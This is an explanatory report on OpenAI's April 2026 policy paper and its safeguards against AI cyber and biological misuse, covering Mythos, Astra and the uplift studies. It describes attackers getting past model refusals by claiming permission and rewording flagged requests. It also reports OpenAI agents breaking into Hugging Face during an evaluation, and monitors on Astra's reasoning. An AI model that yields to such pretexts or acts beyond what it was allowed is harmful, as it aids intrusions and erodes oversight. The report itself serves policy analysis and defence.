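# Risk and misuse safeguards in Sam Altman's April 2026 blueprint for AI regulation

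## The April 2026 paper and the risks it names

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, published a 13-page paper titled "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age: Ideas to Keep People First". It proposes policies for the transition to superintelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms the smartest humans even when those humans use AI. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, OpenAI's accompanying newsletter issue, counts twenty proposals in two groups. Eleven concern the economy, including higher taxes on capital and a public wealth fund. The other nine are safeguards against harm from powerful AI, whether somebody misuses it, a system escapes its developers' control, or a government uses it against democratic values.

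The April paper offers ideas for discussion, not a draft law or a set of promises. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), the web page that introduced the paper, describes the ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory" and invites others to refine them, challenge them or choose among them. The paper has twenty entries, but SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI releases policy document focused on financial impacts and risks of AI* (2026) counts more than two dozen proposals, presumably because several entries contain more than one suggestion.

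### In what sense the blueprint is Altman's

The press linked the paper to Sam Altman, OpenAI's co-founder and chief executive, from the morning it was released. In the Axios column *Sam's superintelligence New Deal*, Allen and VandeHei (2026) wrote that Altman was publishing "a detailed blueprint" for how government should tax and regulate AI and redistribute the wealth from it. Nobody at OpenAI has described Altman as the author. In the Fortune report *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, Goldman (2026) credited the company's global affairs team, which handles its dealings with governments. OpenAI's newsletter credited its "policy and researcher teams".

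These two accounts are easy to reconcile. At an online event on the afternoon of publication, recorded in OpenAI's *Sam Altman on Building the Future of AI* (2026), the moderator, a member of the global affairs staff, remarked on how many researchers had joined the policy people and how early. Adrien Ecoffet, one of those researchers, said it was the first policy document he had actively worked on. Altman praised the researchers for the ideas. The transcript muddles the speakers, but one of them, judging by the context Altman again, recalled his first reaction to reading the blueprint "after the researchers wrote it". So the paper is Altman's in the sense that he runs the organisation that issued it and was the paper's public face. He also used the word "blueprint" himself, though it has since become ambiguous because OpenAI put it in the subtitle of a second, much more detailed document,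 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), dated 2 June and referred to below as the June framework.

### Five risks and a principle

OpenAI packed its main list of risks into one long sentence, which Cyber Daily's *OpenAI ponders the risks created by AI* (2026) reproduces. It runs as follows:

- AI disrupts jobs and entire industries.
- Bad actors misuse the technology.
- Misaligned systems, meaning ones that pursue their objectives in ways their developers or users did not intend, evade human control.
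- Governments or institutions deploy AI in ways that undermine democratic values.
- Power and wealth become more concentrated instead of more widely shared.

The company adds that it expects the benefits to far outweigh the challenges and that it lists the dangers to show why policy has to keep pace.

In a second, more detailed passage on risk, also in Cyber Daily's report, OpenAI splits misuse into cyber harm and biological harm. It also warns that companies deploying AI without adequate safeguards can put pressure on people's social and emotional wellbeing, including young people's, a danger that is not on the list of five. None of the nine safeguards, as OpenAI summarises them, deals with that danger directly, and in the June framework the company left youth protection to the individual states.

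It is not entirely clear who the "bad actors" are. OpenAI names no hostile state in the passages that journalists and critics have quoted, and CADE's *OpenAI outlines policy proposals on economic and safety impacts of advanced AI* paraphrases the risk as misuse by "malicious actors", which is no more specific. Allen and VandeHei used their own phrase, "some rogue nation", for who might use a model to start a pandemic, but Altman spoke of terrorist groups in the interview on which they based their column. He does see other countries as competitors, and wants the United States to build superintelligence "before somebody else does". The distinction matters because restricting access may stop a terrorist group, which may have to use whatever model it can reach, while a state with its own laboratories can train a model regardless of others' restrictions.

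The principle meant to connect the paper's risks to its remedies is that "As capability scales, safety must scale with it." Gardels quotes this line in *OpenAI Proposes A 'Social Contract' For The Intelligence Age*. It comes from the second of the paper's three guiding principles, which concerns mitigating risk; the other two are sharing prosperity and giving people access to AI and a say over it. In practice, the principle points to two tiers of regulation, with the strictest rules for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and lighter rules for the rest. OpenAI draws that conclusion itself, writing that some systems "may need to be controlled for safety" and that taking part in the AI economy should not depend on access to the most powerful models.

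Nemitz (2026), in *The Doublespeak in OpenAI's 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age'*, suspects that this arrangement would protect rich incumbents, because only they could meet the rules for frontier models, and would keep smaller firms below the frontier. Crews (2026), in *Welcome to the Machine*, a paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, fears that small firms will carry a disproportionate share of the compliance burden. A high threshold between the tiers would spare nearly every start-up, which would address much of Crews's concern but little of Nemitz's. OpenAI has specified only "a narrow set of highly capable models", so neither criticism can be ruled out yet.

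Crews also rejects OpenAI's historical argument for the safeguards. OpenAI wrote that electricity, cars and aviation brought new risks along with their benefits, and that people built new systems to manage those risks as the technologies spread. Crews replies that regulators made these industries rigid and cut them off from one another. As an example of the resulting brittleness, he cites the 2021 ransomware attack that shut down the Colonial Pipeline, a main fuel line to the US East Coast. But federal cybersecurity guidelines for pipelines were voluntary before the attack, and the government made some of them mandatory only afterwards, so the example fits OpenAI's account at least as well as Crews's.

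### The nine safeguards

OpenAI's newsletter gives each safeguard a name and a line of description. In substance they are:

- Safety systems for emerging risks: tools, and markets for such tools, to detect and prevent misuse in high-consequence fields like cyber and biology.
- AI trust stack: systems that let people verify what an AI has produced or done and who is accountable for it, while preserving privacy.
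- Auditing regimes for frontier AI: standards and a network of auditors, in preparation for audits before and after deployment of the few models that pose national security risks.
- Model containment playbooks: coordinated plans to limit the harm from dangerous or uncontrolled systems.
- Mission-aligned corporate governance: company structures with accountability to the public interest built in.
- Guardrails for government use of AI: clear legal and technical limits on how governments deploy AI, and better oversight.
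- Mechanisms for public input: structured and representative ways for the public to take part in the design and alignment of AI.
- Incident reporting systems: a way for companies to tell the authorities about failures, misuse and near misses, which are failures that could have caused harm but did not.
- International AI coordination network: a global system of AI institutes that share information about risks, coordinate their evaluations and respond to crises.

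The safeguards cover the five risks unevenly. Most address misuse and loss of control, and one is devoted to undemocratic use by governments. OpenAI addresses job disruption in the economic half of the paper. It also addresses the concentration of power mostly there, through the wealth fund and wider access to AI; the only safeguards that bear on that risk are corporate governance and public input. Nemitz points out that the paper doesn't mention antitrust enforcement, the usual legal remedy when a few firms become too powerful.

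The one-line descriptions mostly omit who would do the work. Salvaggio (2026), in *OpenAI's New 'Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age' is a Policymercial*, reads the paper as making companies responsible for testing models before release and leaving nearly everything after that to the public. That reading fits the containment plans and the tools against misuse. It fits less well with the audits, which would continue after deployment, and the incident reports, which companies would have to file. At the event on 6 April, Altman said that defences across society do not get OpenAI "off the hook" for building safe systems.

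Salvaggio reports that OpenAI looks to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for much of the government's share. CAISI is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models. Frontier developers already work with it on evaluations before release, but voluntarily, and it lacks a secure basis in statute. In the June framework, OpenAI asked Congress to make CAISI permanent and fund it properly. In the April paper, OpenAI asked for a stronger CAISI and for auditing standards drawn up with the national security agencies.

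Some of this was already in state law or about to be. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed a few months before the April paper, requires similar safety planning and disclosure. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar frontier safety measure. It was apparently still pending in June, when the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) described the three together as "recent and pending". OpenAI wrote in the June framework that the three share common requirements.

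Soribel Feliz, a former adviser on AI to the US Senate, told Goldman that participants had already raised all of these ideas at the nine forums on AI policy the Senate held while she worked there in 2023 and 2024. She did not object to the ideas themselves, but thought the paper lacked a way to get from naming a solution to building it. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that has clashed with OpenAI over regulation, found the paper a real improvement on earlier, vaguer ones, and picked out auditing, incident reporting and the limits on government use as good ideas. Both can be right, since the safeguards are more concrete than what OpenAI had published before but still a long way from anything a legislature could vote on.

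### The Axios interview

Altman presented the paper in an interview with Axios co-founder Mike Allen, which Axios released as a video titled *OpenAI's warning*. Allen opened by calling the paper an ambitious new agenda. Altman replied that "agenda is too strong of a word" and that these were ideas, some of which would turn out good and some bad. He also said OpenAI might be wrong about the timing, since society could take much longer to change than the technology does.

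Altman was more definite about the dangers. Asked what was frightening about the coming models, he said that the main areas OpenAI tracks in its Preparedness Framework are cybersecurity and biology. He began to add something but decided to stop at those two. The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's own set of rules for dangerous capabilities and does not bind other companies. The April 2025 version also tracks a third area, AI that improves itself, and sets two thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It reaches "Critical" if it could open new routes to such harm. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

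That limit is the core of Altman's case for the nine safeguards. He told Allen that as long as only a few fairly responsible companies have frontier models, they can keep misuse in check by aligning the models and running classifiers, programs that spot dangerous requests and answers. But he said very capable "open source" models are not far off, meaning open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Once someone has downloaded the weights, the developer can no longer see what that person asks or cut off their access. OpenAI gave the same reason years ago for offering its GPT-3 model only through an online interface, where it could respond to misuse more easily, as it recalled in a comment to a US government inquiry on open model weights. Altman concluded that the companies cannot make the world safe from powerful AI by themselves. Terrorist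 groups trying to design new pathogens with such models are "no longer a theoretical thing", he said, or soon will not be, and society has to be able to withstand the attempt.

He made the point more generally at the OpenAI event the same day. He said classical AI safety thinking assumed that the world would contain very few AIs, and that all would be well if those few behaved. He now expects many AIs from many makers, some of them less careful, so he wants layers of defence outside the companies. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it is awkward for OpenAI. If open-weight models are what defeats the companies' own precautions, the same argument could justify restricting them, but OpenAI opposes such restrictions. In a later statement urging Congress to pass a law before it adjourned, OpenAI wrote that frontier safety policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name",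 and that open models can help, particularly in cybersecurity.

Allen then asked why, if AI was going to be so powerful, the government should not nationalise OpenAI and its competitors. Altman said that in another era the government would have built this technology itself, as it did with the Manhattan Project, the Apollo programme and the interstate highways. But he argued that the United States needs to reach superintelligence first, in a form that reflects its democratic values, and that a government project would probably fail to do so "in the current way the world works", which he called sad. He gave no evidence that a public project would fail, and he has a stake in the question. Instead of nationalisation, he proposed a very close partnership between the companies and the state. When Allen objected that no such partnership existed, Altman answered that OpenAI was already working closely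 with the government.

Altman also discussed how politically feasible the ideas were. He said that building more energy supply to hold down electricity prices had the most political support, while the big changes to tax and the economy were near the edge of what politicians could discuss. He placed audits of frontier systems somewhere in between, calling them a "more complex" matter in which the country should avoid both overregulation and big risks. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026), published the next day, was more pessimistic, judging that the proposals would become viable only if AI caused enough disruption to scramble America's political coalitions.

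Loss of control, the third item on the paper's list of risks, hardly came up in the conversation. The risk became less remote in July 2026, when OpenAI's own agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The independent evaluator METR published an investigation in August. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures*, a later text largely about the balance of power between people and institutions, refers to the incident and warns of risks that "do not originate with malicious humans". Altman's tone had not softened by September, when he said in Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

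### Responses and grants

OpenAI asked for comments on the April paper by email. It offered to support work that built on the paper's ideas with fellowships and research grants of up to $100,000 and up to $1 million in API credits. It also promised discussions from May at the OpenAI Workshop, a new venue in Washington. By 9 June, according to an update on its announcement page, OpenAI had received more than 400 responses and stopped accepting new ones, but was still reviewing candidates for the grants.

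## Defences against AI-aided cyberattacks

The first of the nine safeguards, "safety systems for emerging risks", covers both hacking and biology. OpenAI did not say in its summary who would build the proposed tools or pay for them. It gave a fuller answer for hacking in the last days of April, in a nine-page action plan called *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026). By then its competitor Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, so who should get such models was already a practical question.

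### How a capable model changes attack and defence

Breaking into a computer system through its software takes two skills. An attacker has to find a vulnerability, a mistake in the code that an outsider could use, and then develop an exploit, a way to use that mistake to do something like crash a program or run commands on someone else's machine. The distinction is central to *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Mythos by the research group Epoch AI, because a model can be much better than its predecessors at one skill and only a little better at the other.

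AI also adds scale, because a model can search many programs at once for as long as somebody pays for the computing. In December 2025, Fouad Matin of OpenAI said the main reason to expect higher risk from coming models was their ability to work for long periods, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says*. But he thought any defended system would catch the resulting brute-force attacks fairly easily.

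Defenders can use the same skills to find flaws first, but they must then confirm that each flaw is real, write a fix (a patch) and get users to install it. Researchers who discover a flaw customarily keep it quiet for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch appears, to allow time for this work. A model that makes exploits quick and cheap to develop gives attackers an opportunity during those weeks. Whether AI helps attackers or defenders more therefore depends a good deal on how fast people patch.

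AI models' hacking skill has also grown faster than the testers expected. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in November 2025 that it was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat that trend. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the player breaks into a practice system to retrieve hidden text, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% three months later.

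### Altman's forecast and the record since

In the April interview with Axios, Altman said he suspected that the next year would bring "significant threats we have to mitigate" from cyberattacks. Mike Allen said he had often heard from AI companies that a "world-shaking" attack could come in 2026, and that Altman seemed to agree. "I think that's totally possible", Altman replied. He said that avoiding one would take a tremendous amount of work, and that security companies, the major platforms and governments would all have to use AI to secure their systems quickly. The forecast of a world-shaking attack is almost impossible to test, because if none comes, Altman may have exaggerated the danger or the defenders may have prevented it.

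By early December 2026 nothing on that scale appears to have happened. On 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the first fears about Mythos were looking exaggerated. But only about fifty organisations had the model then, all chosen by Anthropic, so the lack of a major attack was weak evidence of what would happen if criminals had it too.

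The more modest forecast has held up. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes an investigation by the security firm OALABS into a single hacker who broke into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. He was a young man in Addis Ababa who carelessly edited his CV on the server he was attacking from. He gave vague instructions to Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, public models from late 2025, and let them work out most of the technique. He told them he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of the rules and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and each time he got what he wanted by rewording the request.

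State-linked hackers had used much the same trick, telling an AI model that it was doing defensive testing for a security company. In November 2025 Anthropic reported, in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to attack about thirty organisations and had got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, though it sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, a threat report from October 2025, described hackers, some with apparent links to states, using ChatGPT for help with malicious software and phishing. It concluded that they were speeding up old methods and had not gained new offensive abilities.

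These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders can't easily check who was behind an attack, because a laboratory sees only what happens on its own platform and decides how much of its evidence to publish. Still, other assessments also describe a growing threat. According to *5 Takes on Mythos*, by the blogger foxphilip, the International AI Safety Report treated AI-aided attacks as largely hypothetical in 2025, while its 2026 edition covers real incidents, including semi-autonomous attacks by state-level actors. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was making attacks faster, larger and more sophisticated.

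### OpenAI's action plan

OpenAI's plan assumes that attackers will get capable models whatever the leading laboratories do, and that the best response is to equip "trusted defenders" faster. OpenAI rejects both unrestricted release and giving the models only to "a very small number of approved partners". The latter closely fits Anthropic's approach, although OpenAI does not name the company.

OpenAI's trusted defenders include government agencies at every level, banks, infrastructure operators, software and cloud providers, and security companies. OpenAI gives priority to organisations whose work protects thousands or millions of others, and among industries it starts with finance. Many small hospitals, school districts and water utilities could not run such models themselves, so OpenAI plans to reach them through security contractors and programmes supported by CISA, the US government's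 civilian cybersecurity agency. The plan would extend to allied countries later.

The mechanism for all this is Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI had launched in February 2026. The principle is that the more powerful or permissive the model, the stricter the vetting and monitoring of its user. On 14 April, in OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), the company extended the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and offered the highest tier GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model trained to refuse less security work. It followed this with GPT-5.5-Cyber in May. In August it reorganised access into two tiers called Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, which it introduced in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows*. The help page that OpenAI keeps for the programme now sets out the levels as follows:

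| Level | Who can get it | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary users | General models with the normal safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue | Verified individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some general models, but not on Astra, the most capable line |
| Daybreak Red | Approved businesses, with rare exceptions for individuals | Fewer refusals on general models including Astra, plus specialised cyber models for authorised break-in tests |

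An individual who wants Blue access needs a paid account, an identity check and a physical security key, which makes the account harder to steal. Approved users may work only on systems they own or have permission to test, and may not resell the access or build it into products for customers.

OpenAI says it wants clear, objective criteria for access because it does not think it should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". That is plausible for the lower tiers, where access depends largely on an identity check. It is less plausible for the higher tiers, where OpenAI reviews applications, may ask about an organisation's security work, and weighs how far the applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity community. Someone at the company has to judge that, and the help page describes no appeal to anyone outside it.

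For all users, the models refuse some requests and classifiers check for signs of abuse. OpenAI also analyses activity after the fact and compares it with intelligence about known attackers, which can also reveal hijacked trusted accounts. If the risk rises, it can block more requests, cut a user's quota, require a new login or remove access. All of this requires OpenAI to see what users are doing, but security teams often have good reasons to keep their work private. In April OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be fully available to customers whose data it does not retain or who use the models through another company's platform.

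OpenAI asks the government mostly for coordination:

- agreement with the companies on what the main threats are;
- faster sharing of intelligence about attackers and the ways they evade safeguards;
- advice on which sectors and systems to protect first;
- a real-time hub where AI companies, cloud providers and others can share warnings and deploy urgent fixes.

The laboratories would also share information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The plan contains no new legal duty for AI companies, no public budget, and nothing resembling the "markets" of the April proposal, except possibly OpenAI's own subscriptions. *Trusted Access for Cyber*, OpenAI's announcement of the original programme, committed $10 million in API credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure.

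### Anthropic's restricted release

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day after OpenAI published the April paper. Anthropic gave a selected group access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme, so that they could secure important software before others had similar tools. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the first partners.

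Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported the early results on 22 May. In a little over a month, Anthropic and about fifty partners had found more than ten thousand flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Anthropic also ran Mythos on more than 1,000 open-source projects and it flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Human reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model's ratings.

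The figures for repairs are much lower. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws in open-source code, and they had patched 75 of them, or 14%. The count came early in the 90-day window, and Anthropic thinks it missed some unannounced patches. But Anthropic wrote that several maintainers, many of them volunteers, had no capacity left, and that some had asked it to report flaws more slowly. A programme that gives more people better tools for finding flaws, as OpenAI's does, will add to the backlog of unpatched flaws unless it also pays for people or tools to fix them.

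In a review published on 11 June, Epoch AI examined how much of this was due to the model itself. The answer was fairly clear for exploits. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index and found that Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were about equal, partly because some published tests used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older benchmarks.

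The evidence was weaker for finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on record in May was 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with equal spending. In curl, a widely used code library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better, which would still be useful because human checking is in short supply.

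Epoch AI's finding supports a restricted release better than the ten thousand flaws do. Exploits help defenders, mainly by proving that a flaw is real, but attackers need them. If Mythos was far ahead mainly in developing exploits, Anthropic was withholding the skill that mattered most to attackers, while most defenders could look for flaws nearly as well with models they already had.

In practice the two companies' policies have converged. On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. On 9 June it launched a model of the same class for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the model's safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. That summer OpenAI became more restrictive than it had planned because of its next model.

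### Astra and the "Critical" threshold

That model was Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two tests for "Critical" cyber capability, and a model need meet only one. A model meets the first if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help. It meets the second if, given only a goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems from start to finish. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards and security controls the model would need.

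OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and the protection of the model's weights, and began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent. It also paused any internal work with the model that did not yet meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, adds that the company had stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models for two weeks. That pause began after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so Astra was only part of the reason. The largest training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI estimated that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as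 the activity it monitors.

The designation followed on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of developing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI feared that the model had seen some of these flaws in training, so it made a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it also found and exploited two unknown flaws. In trials run by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and, separately, gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

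OpenAI did not fully halt work on Astra, since it continued some training and testing under stricter controls. However, the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified its safeguards, and OpenAI could argue that it did so on the day it raised the alarm. The rule is weak because it lets the company write the standard and judge whether it has met it. OpenAI has since said that it needs an approach that goes beyond the current framework.

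OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days after the designation, following a voluntary government review. The framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, although Axios had earlier described Critical as the level at which a model is unsafe to release. The safeguards had to cover both people misusing Astra and Astra itself acting without authorisation. To limit misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more firmly. In tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account checks have to deal with the rest. To prevent unauthorised action, OpenAI runs monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious tasks, although OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

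The safeguards also burden honest users. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that defenders were already complaining in August of frequent refusals across the leading models. Astra's safeguards can also interrupt long tasks unrelated to security, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported at the time of the designation. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* acknowledges the trade-off in general terms, stating that no system can be guaranteed to prevent all misuse without severely affecting defensive work.

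OpenAI planned to give Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers first and then to Daybreak Blue. According to the help page, which already covers the later GPT-6.2 Astra, only Red customers still get reduced refusals on both models. So the "democratized" access of the April plan doesn't yet extend to the company's strongest models. Altman seems to expect more such delays. He told Axios in September that progress on alignment and safety would probably set the pace of future releases.

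### Open-weight models

Identity checks, monitoring and access tiers work only while the developer controls who can use the model. OpenAI acknowledges this in its plan, where it calls the current lead in capability temporary and expects hacking skill to become available worldwide. Trusted access is therefore a way to use the time before that happens.

Defenders may not have much time before open-weight models catch up with the leading closed ones. The Chinese laboratory Moonshot released its open-weight model Kimi 2.5 in late January 2026, about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and six weeks after GPT-5.2. An independent evaluation that Uren cites found it competitive with both on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Uren adds that users can easily remove an open model's guardrails. He thinks the hacker in Addis Ababa could have done the same work by June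 with Qwen 3.6, which runs on the user's own machine. He concludes that keeping dangerous models away from criminals is "an unwinnable battle" and that governments should concentrate on tightening security and prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk.

He is probably right about the long run, but his own example suggests that control over closed models still has some value. The hacker used closed models, which helped him because they couldn't distinguish a criminal from an authorised tester. Uren observes that only context about the user makes that distinction possible. Trusted access is an attempt to supply this context. The hacker left his full name on the server, and a tier that required proof of identity would at least have slowed him down.

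A developer that publishes a model's weights can't ask users for proof of identity. It could try to make the model worse at hacking by leaving material about cyberattacks out of the training data, but this would probably have a limited effect.

Much of hacking is programming, which a laboratory can't filter out of the training data if it wants its model to write good software. Uren similarly expected a later model, Kimi 2.7 Code, to be better at some security tasks because it was better at coding. People who download the weights can also train the model further on whatever its developer left out.

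Unlike all of these measures, an installed patch protects a system from the flaw it fixes whichever model the attacker uses. Both American companies have begun to put more into repairs. OpenAI started Patch the Planet in June with the security firm Trail of Bits to help secure open-source software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* promises to shift the company's support from finding vulnerabilities towards fixing them and getting the patched software into use. Neither effort does much for the ageing systems that OpenAI's plan lists among the world's longstanding weaknesses, since some are so old that their makers no longer issue patches.

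## Defences against AI-aided biological attacks

The biological half of "safety systems for emerging risks" concerns a more speculative danger than the cyber half. Hackers already use AI models in real attacks, whereas the evidence on biological weapons comes almost entirely from tests and experiments. Altman nevertheless named biosecurity, alongside cybersecurity, when Allen asked him which gap had to be closed within the year. In brief, the argument he made in that Axios interview has four steps:

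1. Frontier models will become very good at helping people do advanced biology. This will help cure diseases, but somebody will also try to misuse it.
2. For now, responsible companies can block the misuse.
3. Open-weight models will soon be good at biology too, without the same controls.
4. Society therefore has to be able to withstand terrorists who try to create new pathogens.

The third step has held up best. The inference from the first step to the fourth is the weakest, because a model can contain a great deal of biological knowledge without enabling its user to produce a pathogen.

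### Whether models help people do biology

Models overtook specialists on written tests some time ago. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites a result from the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical problems in virology laboratories. The leading model outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. In June 2025, Axios reported in *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* that OpenAI executives expected some of the company's next models to reach its "High" threshold for biology. Fortune (2025) stressed the danger that people with little or no scientific training could use them. In July, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as High in biology.

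Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much more a person can do with a model than with a search engine. A test score doesn't measure this. Two studies published in February 2026 did, with very different results.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest randomised trial so far in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. One group of 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

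The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers afterwards pooled all the tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Models therefore most likely gave a modest benefit, and a very large one is improbable.

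Records of participants' activity help explain why the benefit was small. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and beginners were poorly equipped to notice. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. Participants who used the models most did no better at growing cells than those who used them least.

But the trial was too small to reliably detect an effect on tasks this hard. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the models made no difference.

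Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity group SecureBio, tested participants only on work that can be done on a computer. The 57 novices worked on eight sets of biosecurity problems, the most complex of which took up to 13 hours. Ten people without a scientific background alternated between working with and without models. The other 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually did one task each, either with or without models. Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

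The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The comparison favoured the novices, who had ample time, while the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. However, the models often scored higher alone than with a novice operating them, so a more skilful user could presumably have got better results.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, concludes from the two results that models may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That seems right, because both studies used models from about the same period, so a difference between the models is unlikely to explain much of the gap in results.

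The review also suggests that people with some university biology may gain more from AI than complete beginners, because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no clear sign of this in the one task they could analyse, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practice in the main techniques. They cite other work in which AI systems helped trained researchers get results faster. Neither study measured how much a model helps people with some university biology, which is a serious gap because a terrorist group could try to recruit a biology graduate.

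### The case that skill and materials are the real limits

Sceptics of the biological threat argue that information was never the main obstacle. An attacker also needs equipment, materials, time for failed attempts and hands-on skill, which biologists usually learn from other biologists. The laboratory trial is strong evidence for this view. Its participants had a fully equipped laboratory, free supplies and models without classifiers, yet about 95% failed to complete the central tasks. Unlike the participants, a real attacker would have to obtain the materials, set up the laboratory and combine the tasks into one continuous project, preferably without being detected.

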